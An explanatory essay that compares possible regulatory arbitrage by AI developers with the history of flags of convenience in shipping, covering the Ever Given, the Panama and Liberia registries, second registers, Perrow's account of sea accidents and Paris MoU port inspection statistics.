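# Regulatory Arbitrage in AI Development Compared with Flags of Convenience in Shipping

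## What flags of convenience are and what the comparison with AI claims

A flag of convenience is the flag of a country where a foreign shipowner has registered a vessel, usually to pay less tax, hire cheaper crew or work under lighter rules. Critics use this phrase; the neutral term is open registry, a ship register that accepts foreign owners with few or no nationality requirements. More than 70 percent of the world's merchant fleet now sails under flags of convenience, according to *From 'Flags of Convenience' to 'Flags of Deceit'* (Cavalcanti de Mello Filho, 2025). Writers on AI policy have borrowed the idea to ask whether AI companies could place themselves, their computers or their products under the lightest rules available and still sell to customers elsewhere. The general name for this is regulatory arbitrage, which means placing an activity under lighter rules while keeping the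 benefits of operating where rules are stricter.

### One ship and the governments around it

The container ship Ever Given, which blocked the Suez Canal for six days in March 2021, is a typical example. According to the Panama Maritime Authority's *Marine Safety Investigation Report Grounding of MV Ever Given at Suez Canal* (2023), a Japanese company owned 90 percent of the ship and a Panamanian company owned the rest. The ship flew Panama's flag, all 25 crew members were Indian, and the last port inspection before the accident was at Felixstowe, England. A Taiwanese firm operated it, and a ship manager based in Hamburg handled its technical side. The Independent tried to establish who was in charge and found the answer "rather complicated".

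Panama was the Ever Given's flag state, the country whose register lists the ship and whose law governs it. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the 1982 treaty that sets out states' rights and duties in the oceans, a ship may sail under only one flag. On the high seas it is subject, with few exceptions, to the jurisdiction of that flag state alone. Heidar (2026), president of the international tribunal that hears disputes under the treaty, explains in *The Law of the Sea and the International Regulation of Shipping* that the flag state must exercise effective control over the ship's technical, administrative and social affairs. Panama issued the Ever Given's registration, its radio license and the certificate that set its minimum crew. It left most of the safety and pollution certificates to the American Bureau of Shipping, a classification society, or non-governmental body that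 surveys ships against technical rules.

Britain was involved as a port state. Under port state control, a country can inspect foreign ships that enter its ports, and can detain or ban them. A detained ship must stay in port until its owner has repaired serious defects. IMO's *Port State Control*, a guide from the UN's shipping agency, calls these inspections a "second line of defence" behind the flag state, which keeps the primary responsibility. Inspectors check a ship's papers first and look further only if they find clear grounds for doubt. Inspectors at Felixstowe recorded three deficiencies on the ship in February 2020. No port detained it between 2018 and October 2020.

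A port state can act against a foreign ship in its port without the flag state's permission, because the ship is in waters where the coastal state is sovereign. Egyptian authorities held the Ever Given after it ran aground, and it did not leave the country until July 7, 2021, 106 days after the grounding, according to Maritime Professional's *Ever Given Arrives in Rotterdam* (2021). Panama, the flag state, investigated the accident and sharply criticized the Egyptian canal pilots, but it could only advise the canal authority to train them better and to make English the working language, according to gCaptain's *Ever Given Report Faults Suez Canal Pilots in Grounding*.

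The treaty also requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state, but this does not rule out flags of convenience. The tribunal has twice refused to let one country disregard another's registration of a ship because such a link was missing. It interprets the requirement as a duty on the flag state to control the ship after registering it, not as a test of ownership the ship must pass first. *Taming the Beast*, a law review article on the subject, makes the usual complaint that many ships fall under the exclusive jurisdiction of states that have no connection with them and little incentive to regulate.

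Many open registries help shipowners avoid strict rules, but not all do. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho counts Liberia and the Marshall Islands, two of the best-known open registries, among the respected ones. He argues that a small state can run a responsible register if it has a few offices in shipping hubs, uses reputable classification societies and is willing to remove bad ships. He distinguishes these registries from "flags of deceit", states that knowingly shelter the aging tankers that carry sanctioned oil. Registering a ship abroad is therefore, by itself, poor evidence that its owner has escaped regulation.

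### The AI side of the comparison

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. California's SB 53 defines the term more precisely, with a threshold of a model trained using more than 10^26 operations, according to The National Law Review. The law's heaviest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* interprets this limit as aiming the law at the biggest AI companies.

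During training, software adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model does well on its training material. Running the model means using the finished weights to answer questions and perform tasks. Both require compute, the chips and data centers that do the calculations. A developer can keep the weights private and sell access over the internet, or publish them as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter.

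A developer can also use a model inside the company without selling or publishing it, for instance to write its own software. This is called internal deployment. California requires large frontier developers to send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months, according to JD Supra's *California SB 53*.

### Two readings of the same history

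Nussbaum (2023), a security scholar at the University at Albany, gives the pessimistic version of the comparison in *Offshore*. His main model is offshore finance, where a trust in one country owns a shell company in a second, which owns a yacht registered in a third. He imagines a firm that wants to sell election misinformation made with an unprotected text model, although its home country forbids this. A holding company in Bermuda licenses the algorithm from a firm in Ireland, buys training data from a country with weak privacy law, leases a data center in Brazil and sends the profits to Guernsey. Each activity may be legal in the country where it takes place, and no single regulator sees the whole operation.

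Nussbaum uses ships as the decisive example. They are enormous physical objects that anyone can track, yet their owners have built a worldwide system of regulatory arbitrage around them. Nussbaum reasons that if this was possible with ships, countries will find it even harder to keep the owners of software within their jurisdiction.

The conclusion may be right, but it depends less on trackability than it seems to. Owners who registered in Panama relied on a legal rule that gave the flag state first claim on their ships, so they did not need to hide them. That rule is strong. When Italy pursued the Panamanian-flagged tanker Norstar for refueling yachts on the high seas, the law of the sea tribunal held that a state breaches freedom of navigation if it extends its customs and criminal law to such lawful activity, even if it makes the arrest in a port (Heidar reviews the judgment). No treaty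 gives an AI model a nationality or reserves authority over it to one country, so a government that wants to regulate a foreign model offered to its residents does not have to overcome a flag state's claim.

Size and visibility do matter for enforcement. A port inspector can board a ship because the ship has to dock, and Egypt could hold the Ever Given because it was physically there. A file that a user downloads at home never has to pass through a port. The contrast between ships and software is therefore little evidence about whether AI companies will find it easier to leave, but it suggests that regulators may find it much harder to catch the products those companies send back.

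Nussbaum also concedes that the most effective systems in 2023 were large, expensive and owned by big firms with much to lose from lawsuits and reputational damage. He expected models to shrink and spread to smaller, less constrained organizations. His argument is therefore strongest for small operators with copied models and weakest for frontier developers, whose models are the main target of laws such as California's.

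Human Progress' *Will the US Be a Safe Harbor for AI—Or a Roadblock?*, an essay first published in July 2025, uses the history of flags of convenience to argue for regulatory competition. It treats governments as competitors for business and says competition disciplines them as a Burger King across the street disciplines a McDonald's. By its figures, the United States registered half of the world's shipping capacity in the 1950s and registers 0.57 percent today, and it warns that federal licensing of AI could cause a similar decline. It names four "flags of convenience" for AI startups: Singapore, Estonia, the United Arab Emirates and El Salvador.

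This argument has some merit. Licensing can protect established firms from newcomers, and a country that must compete for companies has a reason to drop expensive rules that protect nobody. The respectable open registries also support the essay, since they suggest that an owner can find a cheaper flag that is no worse. But a bad hamburger mainly hurts the person who chose to buy it, whereas an oil spill, or an AI system that helps someone attack a hospital's computers, hurts people who had no part in choosing the rules. Competition for shipowners or developers does not protect them.

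The essay praises its example countries mostly for low tax, quick incorporation, research grants and good infrastructure, rather than for lax safety rules. Estonia belongs to the European Union, whose AI Act applies there, and Human Progress recommends it partly for its compliance with European privacy law. Such advantages give a startup reason to incorporate in these countries, but they are not evidence that a frontier developer would go abroad to avoid testing its models, and the essay names no company that has done so.

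Others make the same forecast to argue for their own policies. *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (United Nations University, March 2026) argues that developers who find safety audits too burdensome might move their work elsewhere, as merchants once landed their goods a few miles down the coast to avoid a king's tax. It proposes common standards that countries recognize across borders. OpenAI has argued against regulation by telling governments that arbitrage will drive development to places with minimal oversight, a claim that *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports and disputes. People who want stricter rules and people who want fewer can both use the belief that AI companies are about to leave to support their case, which is a reason to ask for evidence that any have left.

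### What exactly would move

A ship has one flag, but an AI company has at least three things it could put under another country's rules. These differ enough that evidence about one proves little about the others.

A company's legal seat is the closest equivalent to a ship's flag, because a company can change its legal registration without moving its staff or machines. Shipowners can change flags easily and quickly, a practice called flag hopping, according to NGO Shipbreaking Platform's *Flags of Convenience*, but a large company that moves its seat has to deal with shareholders, tax authorities and existing contracts. A new flag also changes the law that governs a ship at sea, while a new seat changes the company law that applies to a developer and perhaps its tax bill. California's definition of a developer covers any person that has trained a large enough model, and it depends on computing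 and revenue, not the place of incorporation. Some commentators similarly see the scope of the EU's AI Act as an attempt to stop developers from escaping it by relocating themselves or their systems, according to *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025).

Computing and testing have no single counterpart in shipping. Training a model abroad is a little like ordering a ship from a foreign yard, and testing an unfinished system on a foreign public is a little like holding sea trials in another country's waters. The comparison is limited, however, because a data center cannot be moved like a ship. It needs land, power and years of finance, and its customers care where it is. In the World Bank working paper *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, Lokshin (2026) models trade in computing among 85 countries and finds that production costs differ by only 12 to 20 percent, because hardware makes up most of the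 cost and sells at world prices. Small frictions over regulation, finance or trust can therefore cancel the advantage of cheap electricity. Would-be exporters are held back by a lack of institutional credibility, which includes stable regulation and enforceable rules on data. This is evidence against the idea that computing will move to whichever state has the fewest laws, but it is not decisive, because a government could honor its power contracts and still impose no safety requirements on the models trained in its territory.

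A released model resembles the cargo more than the ship. The shipping comparison is weakest here, because cargo is in one place at a time and published weights can be in a million. In *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, Chesterman (2021) warns that it may be impossible to link a harmful AI system to any particular jurisdiction, whereas maritime law requires a ship to be linked to exactly one. A closed model sold over the internet is easier to deal with, since a government can still fine or shut out the supplier. A model in internal deployment raises the opposite difficulty from published weights, because it never leaves the developer and the equivalent of a port inspection would miss it.

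### Four tests for an alleged case

Companies often build abroad, and most of what they do there is unrelated to avoiding AI safety rules, so an alleged case of arbitrage has to pass four tests.

1. Something moved. A company, a facility, a trial or a release went to another country, or went there when the company would otherwise have put it at home. A threat to leave does not count.
2. A rule caused the move. Tax, electricity, chips and local politics are the usual rivals. Barnes (2026), in *If America Doesn’t Want Data Centers, Where Will They Go?*, suggests that technology companies may look to Latin America because American voters have turned against data centers. That would be a real move to a more pliant place, with no AI safety rule behind it.
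3. Oversight became weaker. The new country must in fact ask less of the activity, or check less, than the old one did.
4. The mover kept serving the stricter market. Otherwise it has simply left. When OpenAI cut off ChatGPT in Italy for a time in 2023, an episode that Nussbaum cites as a sign of things to come, it gave up the customers along with the rules.

The second test is the hardest to apply because firms seldom say that they are trying to avoid a regulator. Guillaume Vuillemey, an economist at HEC Paris, tested the motives behind flags of convenience, one-ship subsidiaries and the "last-voyage flags" under which owners send old vessels to be scrapped. He found that evading responsibility was a dominant motive across the industry, but this does not establish the motive of any single owner. On the public record, the Ever Given passes only half of the tests. Its Japanese owner registered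 it in Panama, and it continued to carry goods to Rotterdam and Felixstowe. The accident report does not include the owner's reason for choosing Panama. The ship's certificates were valid, and its inspection record was clean enough that weaker oversight would not be easy to prove.

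## The historical record of how ships left their owners' flags

An individual shipowner's motive is hard to prove, but a century of reflagging makes it possible to compare what different owners stood to gain. Owners moved ships to avoid wage costs, taxes, a ban on alcohol, confiscation, neutrality law and safety rules, often several at once. The comparison with AI depends on how much the safety rules mattered in these decisions.

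### The move to Panama

The US Congress passed the Seamen's Act in 1915, three years after the Titanic sank. The law limited sailors' working hours, regulated their pay, set a minimum standard for their food and ended imprisonment for desertion. It also set rules on lifeboats, required a certain number of qualified seamen on each ship, and required officers and crew to share a language. The language rule was both a safety rule and a labor rule. It helped ensure that crews could understand an order to lower the boats, and it made it harder for owners with American officers to hire the cheapest crews in Asia.

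Panama opened its register to foreign-owned ships in 1919, and American owners soon began to use it. Ships under the Panamanian flag in those years paid their sailors on the Japanese wage scale, far below what Western sailors earned. Changing flags let owners escape both safety rules, such as lifeboat requirements, and higher labor costs, so the dates alone are not enough to tell which motive drove them.

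The Belen Quezada became the first foreign ship on Panama's register in August 1919 and was later used to smuggle alcohol between Canada and the United States. The smuggling does not prove why its owner changed the flag, because the constitutional ban on alcohol took effect only in January 1920. The motive is clearer for the American owners who registered passenger ships in Panama during Prohibition so they could serve drinks on board. This was regulatory arbitrage in the full sense, since they avoided a law and kept their passengers, but the law did not concern ship safety.

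After the First World War, Germany had to surrender its seagoing merchant fleet to the Allies, and the German subsidiary of Standard Oil of New Jersey (Esso) stood to lose its tankers. The historian Rodney Carlisle describes in *Danzig* how Esso tried to avoid confiscation by putting four ships into a new firm in the Free City of Danzig, a small self-governing state under League of Nations protection. The Reparations Commission accepted that it could not seize Danzig ships. The fleet grew to about 32 ships, and in 1935 Esso moved the remaining 25 to Panama.

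Esso's lawyers, Sullivan and Cromwell, were already known for finding the most convenient American state in which to incorporate a company. Carlisle suggests that this skill became a model for choosing a country in which to register a ship. Esso's shipping firm named its first tankers after places around Danzig, the next after figures from Greek myth and many of the later ones after Standard Oil executives. Carlisle takes this change as a sign that the firm had grown confident that the flag would protect a fleet that was plainly foreign-owned.

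Early in the Second World War, the US government approved the transfer of American-owned ships to Panama's flag. The United States was still neutral, and its law restricted voyages by American ships to countries at war. Under Panama's flag, the ships could carry supplies to Britain without drawing the United States into the fighting. Because the US government wanted these owners to avoid its law, the episode is poor evidence that owners changed flags to escape a regulator.

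### How much was about wages

By 1950 a Senate committee was investigating why American owners transferred their ships abroad. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute lists the four causes under discussion: wages, repair costs, inspection and regulation, and taxes. The unions stressed the last three because blaming wages implied that their members were too expensive. But they admitted to a Senate committee that wages made up perhaps 90 percent of the economic handicap.

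The estimate deserves some weight because it is an admission against interest. It attributes about a tenth of the handicap to repairs, inspection and tax combined. But it is only an estimate of average costs, and the owner of a bad ship may fear an inspector much more than the average owner does.

In 1999 the American container line SeaLand had 28 of its 63 ships under foreign flags and saved up to $3.5 million a year on each, or $98 million in total. For a crew of 25, the size of the Ever Given's, $3.5 million is $140,000 a person, so the lower cost of foreign crews could explain much of the saving.

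SeaLand still kept 35 ships under the American flag. American law reserves cargo between American ports for American-flagged ships, and the government pays some owners to keep vessels available for war. An owner who gives up the flag loses access to that cargo and any such payments, which is likely one reason SeaLand did not move all its ships, even though it could save millions on each.

Carlisle (2009), in *Second Registers*, calls shipowners' reasons for leaving their national flags "largely economic". A Norwegian owner who moved to Panama or Liberia could hire a crew from anywhere in the world and paid registration and tonnage fees in place of most income tax. Carlisle (1980), in *The “American Century” Implemented*, put more emphasis on regulation, describing the flag of convenience as a result of Western efforts to improve conditions on ships, with some countries exploiting owners'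 need for a haven from high standards. The two accounts are compatible because many of those standards concerned crew conditions, which cost money to improve.

Crew costs were probably the largest saving behind flags of convenience, but they have no close equivalent in AI. A developer that moved its legal seat to Bermuda would still pay the same salaries to researchers in San Francisco, because its legal seat does not determine whom it may hire there or what they earn. An AI company would therefore need some other reason to move.

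### Liberia and the business of a registry

Panama's flag had become less attractive to shipowners by the late 1940s. Panama had raised its fees and tightened its rules, its politics were unstable, and American unions were hostile to its flag. Its officials had also begun to demand private payments from shipowners, according to Carlisle. Edward Stettinius, who had been Franklin Roosevelt's secretary of state, saw room for a competing registry and designed one for Liberia in 1948.

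Stettinius set up a private American company that ran Liberia's ship registry and included a joint venture with the Liberian government. Of every $100 that the registry earned, $65 went to the company, $25 to the government and $10 to social programs in Liberia.

A flag-of-convenience registry sells a legal status, so the state needs no shipyard, harbor or sailors of its own. Even landlocked Bolivia and Mongolia later opened one. Carlisle describes newly independent countries as marketing their sovereignty, often together with banking and company registration.

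An open registry has an incentive to add ships and skimp on inspections, because each ship brings in fees, inspecting it costs money, and accidents usually happen somewhere else. Many open registries had no inspectors, and some chose not to hire a firm that could supply them. When the Liberian-flagged Amoco Cadiz spilled its oil on the French coast in 1978, the damage fell on people who had received none of the registry's fees.

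The Greek shipowner Stavros Niarchos registered the first ship under the Liberian flag, the *World Peace*, in March 1949. Stettinius died that year, and a Washington bank took over the business. According to the Liberian Registry's *Sharing Our Milestones*, the registry overtook Panama's in the mid-1950s. By the late 1960s it had also passed Britain's to become the largest in the world.

Liberia's registry survived the country's civil wars. It fell behind Panama's but continued to supply 70 percent of the government's total revenue. Charles Taylor, the warlord who became president, signed a contract with a new operator, and the registry became one of his regime's few legal sources of income. A government that depends on this income has a reason not to upset shipowners, who can take their ships elsewhere. After the 1990 fighting, the American managers of Liberia's registry helped the Marshall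 Islands develop its own, which is now the world's third largest.

Some governments have given up registry fees to avoid further embarrassment. Honduras shut its open registry in 1982 because of smuggling. In 2000 a Cambodian transport official told a trade magazine that his government neither knew nor cared who owned the ships flying its flag. Within two years French forces seized a Cambodian-flagged ship for carrying cocaine, and the prime minister then closed the register to foreigners.

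American shipowners cooperated a good deal with the government they were supposedly escaping. Carlisle argues that the registries of Panama and Liberia began as informal second registers for American owners, in two countries that depended on the United States and generally followed its foreign policy. American defense officials worried less about lost taxes than about whether they could requisition the ships in a war. Anyone claiming that AI companies have escaped a state's control would therefore need to show that the state wanted to control them.

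### Who registers the world's ships now

Three registers dominate world shipping. Statisticians usually compare them by deadweight tons, the weight that ships can carry. The January 2025 figures come from *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025), by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. The January 2026 figures come from UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport*. *A Growing, Aging Global Fleet Faces a New Era of Shipping Disruption* (Schuler, 2026) reports the world total used to calculate the 2026 shares, 2.53 billion deadweight tons.

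| Register | January 2025, million deadweight tons | Share of world fleet | January 2026, million deadweight tons | Share of world fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberia | 424 | 17.4% | 447 | 17.7% |
| Panama | 371 | 15.2% | 350 | 13.8% |
| Marshall Islands | 305 | 12.5% | 318 | 12.6% |
| All three | 1,101 | 45.1% | 1,115 | about 44% |

UNCTAD's growth rates show that the three had a combined share of 46.5 percent in January 2024, though some accounts give that figure for January 2025. Their share has therefore fallen slightly for two years, mainly because Panama has lost ships.

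Panama's losses continued in 2026, for a reason unrelated to its own rules. In January its Supreme Court canceled a Hong Kong company's concession to run two ports on the Panama Canal. According to The Maritime Executive's *Big Three* (2026), an industry opinion article, Chinese authorities then sharply increased inspections and detentions of Panamanian-flagged ships, and owners left the register in record numbers. Panama lost about 5 percent of its gross tonnage, a measure of ships' size. Owners evidently change flags quickly when ports make a flag expensive to use, whatever the reason.

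UNCTAD gives a larger figure, 70 percent, for the share of world capacity that flies a flag other than its owner's. This is close to the share that Cavalcanti de Mello Filho gives for flags of convenience, but foreign flags are a wider category. A Greek-owned ship registered in Singapore has a foreign flag, but Singapore is not on the best-known list of flags of convenience, which is kept by the International Transport Workers' Federation, a union body. *SSMR Vol. 08* (2025), from the German shipping research institute ISL, puts the ten largest open registries' share of world tonnage at 55 percent.

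The ships on these registers are mostly large. In January 2025 the top three registers had 45.1 percent of the world's carrying capacity but only 16.2 percent of its vessels. Liberian-registered ships averaged about 76,000 deadweight tons, and American-registered ships under 4,000. Indonesia had more ships than any other flag state, most of them small, and Indonesian owners kept 88 percent of their capacity under the national flag. This is what one would expect if owners use foreign flags for ships that trade between countries and the national flag for ships that serve the home market.

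UNCTAD's ownership figures also weaken Human Progress's argument that America's shrinking register is a warning about regulation. American owners control only 1.9 percent of world capacity, and 77 percent of that flies a foreign flag. If all of those ships switched to the American flag, the American share would rise from about 0.5 to about 1.9 percent, far below the half of world shipping that the essay reports for the 1950s. Most of the decline must have other causes, chiefly that other countries now own most of the ships.

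### The genuine link and the second registers

Governments used treaties to try to tie ships more closely to the countries whose flags they flew. The 1958 Geneva Convention on the High Seas required a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state, and the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea repeated the requirement. Neither treaty defined the link, and rulings by the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea left other countries unable to refuse to recognize a ship's flag because the link was missing.

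A third treaty, the 1986 UN Convention on Conditions for Registration of Ships, tried to define what the link required. A flag state would have had either to hold an economic stake in the ownership of its ships or to provide sailors for their crews. To enter into force, the treaty needed 40 countries with at least 25 percent of world tonnage between them. Only 24 had signed or ratified it by 2012, and it is still not in force in 2026. Countries with small fleets could not meet the tonnage condition by themselves, and countries with large open registries had the least reason to join.

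Even if the treaty had come into force, it might have achieved little, because a test of ownership is weak when the true owner is so easy to conceal. An owner can form a company in the flag state and, where the law allows, own it through bearer shares, which belong to whoever physically holds them.

European governments also competed for the ships by opening second registers, at home or in a dependency, with lighter rules than their main ones. Britain began in 1984 with the Isle of Man, and Norway and the Netherlands followed in 1987. Carlisle counts eleven second registers by 1998, including that of the Marshall Islands, which he treats as American. Second registers let owners keep a national flag, or the flag of a dependency, while hiring most or all of the crew abroad and paying less tax. Some also weakened the rules on union representation.

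Second registers had mixed results. Carlisle credits some with saving a national fleet that would otherwise have gone to foreign registries, and Danish owners still keep half of their tonnage under their own flag. German owners, who also have a second register, keep 11 percent. Norway's international register shrank from 880 ships in 2002 to 687 in January 2025. The second registers of Norway, Denmark, Madeira and the Isle of Man together held 4.1 percent of world capacity in 2025, less than Malta's open registry. ISL finds that Europeans control about 36 percent of the world fleet, while only 16 percent flies a European flag.

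The policy gave owners some of the advantages they had sought under foreign flags, which slowed the departures but did not reverse them. The transport workers' federation later declared several of the second registers flags of convenience because of working conditions on their ships. UNCTAD reports that in 2025 the United States was considering a similar policy, with an international register in the US Virgin Islands.

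The Isle of Man is the most direct evidence that safety rules drove some owners away. In the mid-1990s it charged £375 to register a ship, plus the cost of a survey, and no tonnage tax afterwards. A maritime consultant calculated that it was the cheapest register for large tankers. Panama and Liberia charged much more and still had far more ships. Carlisle concludes that many owners paid extra for a less regulated flag to avoid the Isle of Man's requirement that ships be well maintained and meet the environmental conventions.

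Fees are small beside wages, however, and some owners may have stayed with Panama or Liberia because their banks and lawyers knew those registries. The Isle of Man also attracted owners who wanted a good reputation; its marketing coordinator said they were choosing it over more discredited registers. While some owners looked for strict rules, others avoided them through registries such as Cyprus, which became known for accepting worn-out Greek-owned ships.

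### Perrow's explanation of accidents at sea

Even if every owner had left for cheaper crews, the new flags could still have made shipping more dangerous. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), a study of failures in high-risk industries, the American sociologist Charles Perrow examined the causes of ship accidents more broadly. He judged marine transport to be an error-inducing system, an industry whose structure and incentives make accidents likely and hinder learning from them. The faults in such a system reinforce one another, so improvements in one part tend to be cancelled by other parts.

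Radar was one of Perrow's examples. It should have prevented collisions, but captains under pressure to arrive on time used it to go faster in poor visibility. Perrow also examined collisions between ships that would have passed safely if one had not turned late. The officers had formed a mistaken picture of what the other ship was doing and acted on it.

Several features of the industry made such mistakes more likely. Owners pressed captains to keep to schedules, and a captain who waited for fog to clear cost them money. Ships had a steep hierarchy, so a junior officer who noticed the danger might not challenge the captain. Insurance covered ships and cargo, and owners could pass the premiums on through freight rates, so they gained little from being safer than their competitors.

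The victims were also in a weak position to demand change. Most were low-status, poorly organized sailors, or people on polluted coasts who had no connection with one another before the spill. Perrow contrasted this with aviation, where influential people fly on the same aircraft as everyone else, passengers can avoid an airline with a bad record, and public investigators look for the cause of each crash. Courts dealing with accidents at sea were mostly concerned with who should pay.

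Perrow's explanation includes flags of convenience under the weakness of regulation. Countries competed for ships and put their own economic interests first, while the international shipping agency could do little more than advise. Perrow gave no percentages, but he treats flags as one contributor among several. A ship that returned from Liberia's register to Norway's would still be subject to the others, which involve schedules, captains and insurance.

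Flags of convenience can still make the other problems worse. An owner who can hire anywhere can choose sailors without a strong union, who will find it harder to refuse a dangerous order or protest afterwards. Perrow's explanation therefore doesn't show that the flags were harmless, although it suggests that abolishing them would have left much of the danger in place. His account of regulation is also old, written too soon after European countries agreed on regular port inspections in 1982 for him to judge their effect.

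Schedules, deference and victims with little power could also cause accidents at an AI company that never left its home jurisdiction. A California developer that rushes a release because a competitor is close behind has the kind of problem Perrow described, even if it obeys every local law. Evidence that AI companies behave dangerously is therefore not, by itself, evidence of regulatory arbitrage.

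### The case for open registries

Defenders of open registries first argue that they create jobs for seafarers from poorer countries. In 2010 the secretary-general of the International Maritime Organization said that these registries had given shipping the flexibility to recruit in new places, and that developing and newly industrialized countries now supplied most of the world's seafarers. Many come from the Philippines. A Norwegian sailor who lost his job to a Filipino had a real grievance, but the Filipino gained work he could not have had under a national crew rule, and his wages helped support a poorer economy.

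Unions reply that this flexibility harms crews. The transport workers' federation accuses flags of convenience of allowing long hours and unsafe conditions, and says that some owners fail to pay their crews or abandon them in distant ports. The jobs argument can justify paying a Filipino sailor less than a Norwegian one, but it cannot justify failing to pay him at all. A registry can allow lower wages and still punish owners who withhold them.

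The large registries also score well in the shipping industry's own ratings. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, grades flag states on 19 criteria, including port inspection results and the treaties they have ratified. The five largest open registries (the Bahamas, Liberia, the Marshall Islands, Malta and Panama) each had at most one negative mark, according to MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026). All five have joined the six treaties that shipowners regard as the core of maritime regulation. China and the United States have not joined all six.

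The inspection results are more persuasive than shipowners' praise or treaty ratifications because foreign officials produce them. Shipowners have an interest in praising the flags they use, and a government can ratify a treaty without enforcing it. The results also suggest that a flag's quality can change while its legal form stays the same. Liberia was an open registry when the tankers Torrey Canyon and Argo Merchant ran aground under its flag in 1967 and 1976, and it still is. The Maritime Executive now attributes part of the registry's growth to a good inspection record, which makes the flag attractive to charterers, banks and insurers as well as owners.

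## What port inspection data show about controlling badly run ships

After a Liberian-flagged tanker polluted the French coast, European governments built a system of port inspections whose results now help Liberia attract shipowners. Such inspections, known as port state control, let a government deal with a dangerous ship when the flag state does not. Researchers have used decades of inspection records to test how well they work.

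### How port inspections became a system

*Vessels at risk and the effectiveness of Port State Control inspections* (Mejia, Cariou and Wolff, 2010) reports that eight North Sea countries agreed in The Hague in 1978 to cooperate in inspecting foreign ships in their ports. The agreement dealt mainly with living and working conditions on board. It was about to take effect that March when the Amoco Cadiz ran aground off Brittany and spilled more than 220,000 tons of crude oil. Deutsche Flagge's *History • Mission* attributes the accident to steering gear failure, poor monitoring of the ship's condition, inadequate crew training and weak safety management. Inspectors who looked mainly at cabins, food and contracts would have missed most of these problems.

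The public outcry pushed European governments toward a broader agreement that also covered safety and pollution. Fourteen countries signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control in January 1982, and it took effect that July. The agreement is an arrangement between maritime authorities, not a treaty. Both it and the organization behind it are called the Paris MoU. The organization now has 27 active members, which cover Canada and most of coastal Europe. Russia's membership has been suspended since May 2022. Other regions have similar groups, including the Tokyo MoU in Asia and the Pacific.

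Members check foreign ships against international conventions, not a safety code of their own. The conventions cover matters such as fire safety, oil pollution, crew training and working conditions. The list began with seven conventions (Paris MoU, 2022) and had grown to 17 conventions and protocols by 2018.

Some flag states have not joined all the conventions, but the 2018 text of the Paris MoU's *1982 Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control* (1982) requires that their ships receive "no more favourable treatment" than others. An owner therefore gains nothing in a Paris MoU port by registering in a country that has stayed out of a convention, although each member enforces only the conventions that its own country has joined.

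Inspectors cannot board every ship, so they select by risk. Each ship has a risk profile based on its type, its age, its deficiencies and detentions over the past 36 months, and the records of its flag, its classification society and the company that runs it. The profile determines how often and how thoroughly inspectors check the ship. They must inspect "Priority I" ships and may inspect "Priority II" ships, and each country has to carry out a "fair share" of the region's inspections, as a Council of the EU document explains. The sharing matters because ports compete for traffic. If Rotterdam inspected strictly and Antwerp did not, the owners of bad ships would prefer Antwerp.

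An inspector who finds a defect that is clearly hazardous to safety, health or the environment must make sure the owner removes the hazard before the ship goes to sea, detaining the ship if necessary. If the port cannot handle the repair, the ship may sail to a suitable yard. The owner pays for any inspection that justifies a detention, and the port keeps the ship until the owner pays or provides a guarantee. The owner can appeal, but the ship stays detained in the meantime. Inspectors must not work for classification societies or have a commercial interest in the ship or the port.

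Members can also ban a ship from every port in the region. The 2018 text recommends a ban after a third detention within 24 or 36 months, depending on how badly the ship's flag performs. A first ban lasts at least three months, a second 12 months and a third at least 24 months. A ship can also be banned if it leaves port while detained or doesn't go to the agreed repair yard.

Inspection results go into THETIS, a database that the European Maritime Safety Agency runs. An inspector in Piraeus can see what colleagues found in Rotterdam, and the public can look up individual ships.

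### How the Paris MoU rates flags

The Paris MoU sorts flag states into a White List, a Grey List and a Black List according to how often inspectors detain their ships. It uses three years of results and leaves out flags with fewer than 30 inspections. The Paris MoU's annual report for 2025 explains the formula, which can be written in one line:

allowed detentions = Np ± 0.5 ± z√(Np(1 − p))

N is the number of inspections of the flag's ships, and p is a yardstick detention rate, which the members have set at 7 percent. Np is therefore the number of detentions the flag would have at exactly that rate. The square root is the typical chance variation in this number. Multiplying it by z, which is 1.645, gives a margin for 95 percent certainty, and the 0.5 is a small correction because detentions come in whole numbers. A flag goes on the Black List if its detentions exceed the limit calculated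 with the plus signs, on the White List if they fall below the limit calculated with the minus signs, and on the Grey List if they fall between the two.

Inspectors detained Panamanian ships 338 times in 5,731 inspections from 2023 to 2025, which puts Panama on the White List, 31 detentions below the limit of 369. The calculation starts from a 7% detention rate, which would mean 401.2 detentions. The standard deviation is 19.3, and multiplying it by z gives a margin of 31.8. Adding the margin and 0.5 to 401.2 gives the Black List limit of 433, and subtracting them gives the White List limit of 369.

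Cameroon's ships had only 138 inspections, which gives limits of about 4 and 15 detentions. Inspectors detained them 44 times, or in almost one in three inspections.

| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Detention rate | White List limit | Black List limit | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | 331 | 392 | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | 408 | 476 | White |
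| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | 369 | 433 | White |
| Saint Vincent and the Grenadines | 245 | 19 | 7.8% | 10 | 24 | Grey |
| Palau | 517 | 60 | 11.6% | 26 | 46 | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | 4 | 15 | Black |

The Paris MoU ranks flags within the lists by an "excess factor". Analysts find it by repeating the calculation, moving the yardstick up or down by three percentage points each time, until the flag no longer exceeds the limit. Cameroon has the worst excess factor of any flag, at 7.14, and its ships would still be over the Black List limit if the yardstick were 25 percent.

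The formula allows for chance when a flag has few inspections. A flag with as many inspections as Cameroon stays on the Grey List with any detention rate between about 3 and 11 percent, because a few inspections could shift its rate that much by chance. For Panama, which has far more inspections, the range is only 6.4 to 7.6 percent.

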